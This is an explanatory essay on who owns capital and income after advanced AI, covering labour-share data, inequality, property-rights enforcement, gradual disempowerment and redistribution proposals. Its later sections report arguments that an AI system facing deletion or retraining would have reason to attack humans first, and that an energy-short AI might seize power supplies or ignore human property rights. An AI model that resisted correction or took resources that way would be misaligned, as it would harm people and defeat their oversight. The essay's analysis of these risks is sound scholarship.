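Trammell and Patel assume that humans keep the capital and ask which humans will own it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital then needed workers.

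Suppose the owners of capital have $100 billion earning 10%, or $10 billion a year. If they double their capital and there are not enough workers to use it, the return might fall to 4%, and the owners would earn $8 billion a year. Each worker would have more tools and earn more. Any one owner still gains by saving, but when all of them save, much of the benefit goes to workers.

Robots that can do the workers' jobs end the labour shortage. If the return on the doubled capital falls only to 9%, the owners' income rises to $18 billion. Saving by the richest then no longer narrows the gap and can widen it.

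It would also become harder for people and countries to catch up with richer ones. A founder with a good idea can now become richer than someone with an old fortune, but this would stop if AI systems started the companies and investors owned those systems. Poor countries have been able to catch up by bringing machines and know-how to workers whose labour was poorly used. Trammell and Patel expect that, without this advantage, countries' relative incomes per head would stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital.

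Natural resources might not help poor countries much for a long time. They generate only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. Shulman's plan to share resource revenues would therefore pay little at first. It would pay well once land and energy became the main limits on growth, a change that Trammell and Patel also expect eventually.

Wealthier investors tend to earn higher returns, partly because good investment advice and access to deals have fixed costs, which matter less to a large fund. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. If the rich earned 12% and everyone else 10%, and both reinvested everything, the ratio between their fortunes would double about every 38 years.

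Small investors also cannot buy shares in most private companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of software, ideas and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. This also supports the critics' point about index funds, although here the gains go to rich humans. AI might make it easier to value such firms or to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would disappear.

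### Who owns American capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If one picks two people at random, the average gap between them is twice the Gini coefficient times the average amount. For American incomes before redistribution the coefficient is 0.42, so the gap is 84% of the average income. For wealth it is 0.75, and the gap is 150% of the average wealth. (Trammell and Patel first gave 0.83 for wealth, and changed it after the bank UBS took down the report they had used.)

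About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

People hold very different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes little to an automated economy. It also comes with little land for the money, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

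Company shares are more likely to gain from AI, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shareholdings at well over 0.9.

Even 1% could be worth a lot in a large enough economy. If total income rose a hundredfold and all of it went to shareholders in today's proportions, the poorer half would receive, on average, twice what the average American receives now. But many of them own no shares and would receive nothing.

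### Whether capital would take nearly all income

All of this matters less if workers keep a large part of total income. The evidence so far suggests that machines do not easily replace workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result robust for the United States. The studies are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they cover 1961 to 2017, when machines still needed people to operate them, so they are weak evidence about machines that can do a whole job.

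Even if machines become easy to substitute for workers, capital's share of income might stop well short of 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly at every task or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always covers the machine's loss of value plus the return savers require. AI hardware loses value quickly because fast progress makes it obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new machines must earn at least 33% a year forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

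A 33% return is high by today's standards, but a robot factory that could produce goods worth as much as itself within three years would reach it. Sustaining that return forever would be harder, since land or energy would eventually run short. But a shortage might not preserve the workers' share, because the owners of the land and energy could collect the income instead. Albrecht's basic model divides income only between capital and labour, so it cannot show who would gain.

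People might also go on paying for other people. Trammell took up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starting with a simple formula for how much satisfaction someone gets from machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one. Yet if L stays at 1 while K grows, labour's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People then have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, while a concert by human musicians is worth as much as before. This result goes much further than Hanson's example of the human waiter, because labour could end up with nearly all income even though people never care very much about human work.

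Trammell doubts that this will happen. One reason is that a human concert takes up an evening that someone could spend on better entertainment, so people might turn it down even if it were free. Another is that inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% now, because other companies developed so many alternatives. Lawsuits, marketing and weapons could also absorb a great deal of machine work, since each side wants more than its rivals have.

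He concludes that a preference for work done by humans will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without reversing it, though he thinks wages could still rise in absolute terms. A few star performers might receive most of labour's income. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are currently less than 0.6% of GDP, so the sector would have to grow enormously to support everyone else.

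### The American labour share in late 2026

Labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) index fell by another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4%.

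Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the fall in the labour share came too early for today's AI to have caused it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that the share stayed near 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. The fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier recoveries. Haver Analytics, writing about data up to the first quarter of 2026, said that a further decline caused by AI "hasn't happened yet". The share has fallen in both quarters since, but two quarters are too few to show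 whether AI is responsible.

Some of the long decline in the labour share comes from how businesses report income. Changes in American tax law encouraged many owners to set up firms whose profits pass straight to their personal tax returns, so pay for their own work shows up as profit. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, attribute a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this shift. Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, accepts the correction but thinks the remaining decline matters. He quotes figures showing that hourly wages have risen 3% since the end of 2019, after inflation, while profits have risen 50%.

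Long (2026) argues in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that a lower wage share does not mean larger payments to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest together grew by 52%. Much of the other income went to landlords and homeowners, to the government in taxes, or into profits that companies kept to reinvest. These retained profits grew by 168%. In the pensioner scenario, however, rent also counts as capital income, and retained profits still belong to shareholders.

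## Whether property rights would still be enforced: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

People can live on dividends or rent only if somebody makes companies and tenants pay. Most economic models of a world after AI assume that this will happen. A share in a company is usually an entry in a firm's database, and the title to a house is an entry in a public register. These entries are worth money because courts and police act on them. To keep enforcing them, a state has to know who is breaking the rules, have enough force to stop them, and want to stop them. Communist and colonial governments took people's property even though they had plenty of force to protect it.

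Hanson argued that robbing pensioners would be hard to organise. Since 2025, the dispute has mostly been about whether states would still want to protect people they needed nothing from.

### What governments need from people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. Citizens influence governments openly through elections, but they may have even more influence because governments need them to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and obey most laws without coercion. This need helped spread public schooling and the vote, since states that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to educate people and give them a say. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd or may stand aside while somebody overthrows him.

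AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and make it easier to watch people and break up protests. This could happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because it expects its rivals to do so. Parliaments and courts might look much the same while ministers and judges came to rely on AI advice they could not check. This is institutional drift, in which institutions gradually lose their reasons to serve people but keep their outward forms.

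Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. Hanson's pensioners are relatively disempowered from the start, so he and his critics agree on much of the scenario and disagree mainly about how long it would last.

This could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. An American household uses roughly 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If a computer could earn $5 from each kilowatt-hour, the household would have to pay about $50,000 a year to keep its supply. A pensioner with enough shares in power companies could afford this, but one whose savings were in ordinary houses might not. If humans became a tiny part of the market, companies might also stop making things that only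 humans need, or let the supply chains for them decay.

Paying pensions through the state does not remove the problem, because citizens would then depend on the government for income, instead of the government depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could therefore protect people from the market by giving the state economic power over them.

### How owners could lose their property

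The simplest way for property rights to fail is seizure, and capital is easier to seize than skill. A government can take an automated factory and keep it running without the former owner, but even after taking a surgeon's savings, it still needs the surgeon's cooperation to get an operation.

Taxes could have a similar effect without anyone breaking the law. Suppose an acre of farmland earns $500 a year from crops, but an AI firm would pay $50,000 a year to put computers on it. An 80% tax on the land's rental value would then be $40,000, which the owner could not pay by farming. She could rent the land to the firm, keep $10,000 after tax and buy her food. That would make her richer unless food became too expensive, which might happen if most farmers did the same.

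Such a tax would remove the protection that farmland owners had in refusing to sell. It also closely resembles the resource charges that Shulman favours. Trammell and Patel note that a land tax cannot exceed what the land can earn, because nobody would want to own land taxed above that level. That limit would not help the farmer, since it depends on what the highest bidder can earn from the land. Lawmakers could exempt homes and a certain amount of farmland, but the owners would depend on lawmakers to keep the exemption in place.

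Owners might also be unable to find out what they own. Someone with an index fund never sees the factories and relies on statements, auditors and news reports. If AI makes it easy to forge records, voices and video, she may struggle to prove her identity or to tell whether a dividend is the right size. A manager who secretly took 2% of a fund each year would have taken half of it after about 34 years. But banks and auditors have long experience of forgery, and AI can help them detect it. The greater danger may be laws and contracts so complicated that no human can follow them without an AI adviser. The owner would then need to be sure that the adviser acted in her interest, which is Bostrom's control problem again.

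Institutional drift would make all of this harder to resist. Human owners would keep all their legal rights, but a court could take 20 years to hear their complaints, or a regulator that still existed could stop investigating.

### What oil-funded states suggest

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with one that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state. The rulers of a rentier state have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

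The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil money may do more to keep an existing dictatorship in power than to destroy an established democracy. Some rulers also treat their citizens generously without needing their taxes. Kuwait and Qatar provide their citizens with public jobs, free health care and subsidies, though they give them much less political power than Norway does. This is fairly close to a comfortable version of relative disempowerment. But most residents of both countries are foreign workers, who do not receive the same benefits, so how well people are treated depends greatly on whether the rulers count them as their own.

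In another respect, the comparison with oil states may be too reassuring. Oil states still need human soldiers, police officers and engineers, as well as customers abroad, while a fully automated state might need none of them. The fact that Gulf monarchies pay pensions without needing taxes therefore doesn't establish what the rulers of such a state would do.

### Whether people could keep their influence

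Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspect that the argument from dependence is too fatalistic. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), they point out that essentially every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour the market values little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They also explain how these payments could continue even if nobody needed the recipients. If one rich person evades tax, the others pay for a legal system that forces him to comply. Each of them goes along with this because the system would punish them too if they refused.

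This is a good reply to the claim that a state must abandon people as soon as they stop being useful. But the same mechanism could keep a much less generous system in place, because it punishes people for breaking whatever rules exist. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could upset such an arrangement. Today's payments also come from countries where workers are a large part of the electorate and humans make up the army. These payments show that people who work will support many who don't, but the pensioner scenario requires more than that.

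Some political scientists think democracy spread because industry gave economic power to workers who could easily organise, and that it would fade if they lost that power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also get power from being able to destroy things, and that this ability may be widespread even when nobody needs their work. AI might, for example, let many more people engineer biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope that a society could share out a milder form of this power, too weak to cause a catastrophe but strong enough for citizens to demand a say in the laws. They compare the change to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which many people now get from the gym. They do not expect democracy to survive by default, and they leave open what form the power should take. Biological weapons would give some people far too much of it, while a weaker threat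 might not deter an automated police force.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and skilled professionals may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. His "social singularity" is an upheaval that people cause because they expect transformative AI, and it could happen before that AI arrives.

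The objection is strongest for the next few years, while governments still need workers and soldiers. People could use that time to secure property and legal protections. The objection is less convincing for later periods. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. If automated police can stop a revolt, people's willingness to revolt may not help them much. A successful revolt could also hurt pensioners, since a movement that destroyed or confiscated the AI companies would deprive them of the shares they live on.

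### How much control different safeguards would give

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the income by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. A universal basic income gives them very little, because they receive cash and can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies, but own none of the capital. A sovereign wealth fund gives them somewhat more, because the state owns shares on their behalf and can vote at shareholder meetings. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Under universal basic capital, the state gives each citizen income-earning assets, and citizens can vote as shareholders themselves.

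Ownership would also help if companies moved abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, it will have twice as much capital as the country that raised taxes after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. A basic income that depends on domestic taxes could therefore lose its funding quickly. Shareholders can still receive their dividends after a company leaves, provided somebody enforces their claim in the new country.

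A cash payment would let people choose whether to buy capital, but Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might provide capital directly. Many people might save too little because they were used to living on wages or trusted the payments to continue. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who had not bought any capital themselves, from a few very powerful owners. The state may also be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

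Basic capital is still a claim that courts must enforce. A government willing to stop paying a basic income might also cancel citizens' shares, though it would have to break more laws. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen some physical equipment with a switch that lets the owner turn it off or even destroy it. Citizens could then shut down part of the economy, as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be immensely dangerous if done badly, because the switches might control critical infrastructure.

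New machines would also need switches. If the capital stock doubled every 18 months and only the original machines had switches, those machines would make up a quarter of the stock after three years and about 1% after ten. Citizens would also need to organise, since one person turning off one machine would achieve very little.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies across several possible futures. If some essential tasks still require people, workers keep a substantial share of income, and inequality rises temporarily but eventually falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. AI software receives a shrinking share because it is easy to copy. A tax on the use of AI models might help at first, but it would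 become ineffective as that share shrank.

With full automation, taxes on physical capital could reduce income inequality if they paid for a basic income. The payment would have to rise with capital income, and owners would have a reason to lobby against that. Income from universal basic capital would rise automatically, and the policy would also reduce inequality of ownership, but people must not be able to sell their holdings or acquire other people's. Growiec and colleagues consider universal basic capital one of the most promising policies.

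They also describe a future in which AI systems own capital alongside humans. The human share of the economy gradually approaches zero, although inequality among humans may fall. In their worst case, AI systems ignore human property rights and decide what humans receive, which could be nothing. The policy comparison assumes this does not happen, so it is useful evidence about how to divide capital income, but not about whether anyone would keep enforcing the division.

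### Giving AI systems property of their own

Another proposal is to give AI systems a reason to preserve the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would therefore have reason to disable humans first, and humans who realised this would have reason to attack before it did.

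In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a winner could destroy the courts along with the other side.

Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system might buy computing time and pay for it with a vaccine design. A surprise attack would gain the attacker 5,000 but end the trading. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack, so both sides would prefer peace as long as each expected the other to keep it.

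In *44*, a podcast interview, Filan asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new laws. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with one another often. It would be hard to build a complex economy on reputation while an AI system's owner could lawfully take everything the system earned.

The figure of 1,667 doesn't account for people, and perhaps AI systems, valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and the attack remains more attractive. For the argument to work, both sides must be very patient or the trades must become more valuable over time.

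A more basic problem is that pensioners have no useful work to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the long run unless human labour remains valuable to AI systems. They think it could remain valuable even if AI were better at everything. A system short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans do not need chips to live. But if it were short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

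Trading resources would help only until the resources had changed hands. Rent could continue for longer, but it gives an AI tenant little reason to protect its landlord, because the tenant would keep both the land and the rent if the landlord disappeared. The tenant might still respect the landlord's title because other AI systems relied on the same property law. Giving more AI systems property would strengthen that motive. This reasoning is close to Hanson's argument about robots.

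Because war destroys resources, both sides could also have reason to keep the peace, though perhaps on poor terms for humans. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from war and humans 4%. Both sides would then be better off with a deal that left humans only 5%.

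AI property rights could therefore make expropriation less likely but dilution more likely. People who worry about value passing from human owners to AI systems want to stop those systems from trading and owning things, whereas Salib and Goldstein want to let them. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems could use their wealth to become so powerful that the risk of war would no longer deter them, so they would not let the systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also protect AI systems' property only if the systems did not use it to become more dangerous to humans. But AI systems could obey all these rules and still increase their share of wealth by reinvesting more of their income than humans do.

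A tax on AI-owned wealth could slow or stop this. Salib and Goldstein worry that governments might set taxes so high that AI property rights would mean little. But they note that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants that heavily, even though these groups often cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. A moderate tax might leave AI systems with enough to lose while keeping the human share from collapsing. The state would have to be both willing and strong enough to make AI systems pay it. A ban on AI ownership would also require such a state, and AI systems that owned nothing would have less to lose by defying the ban.
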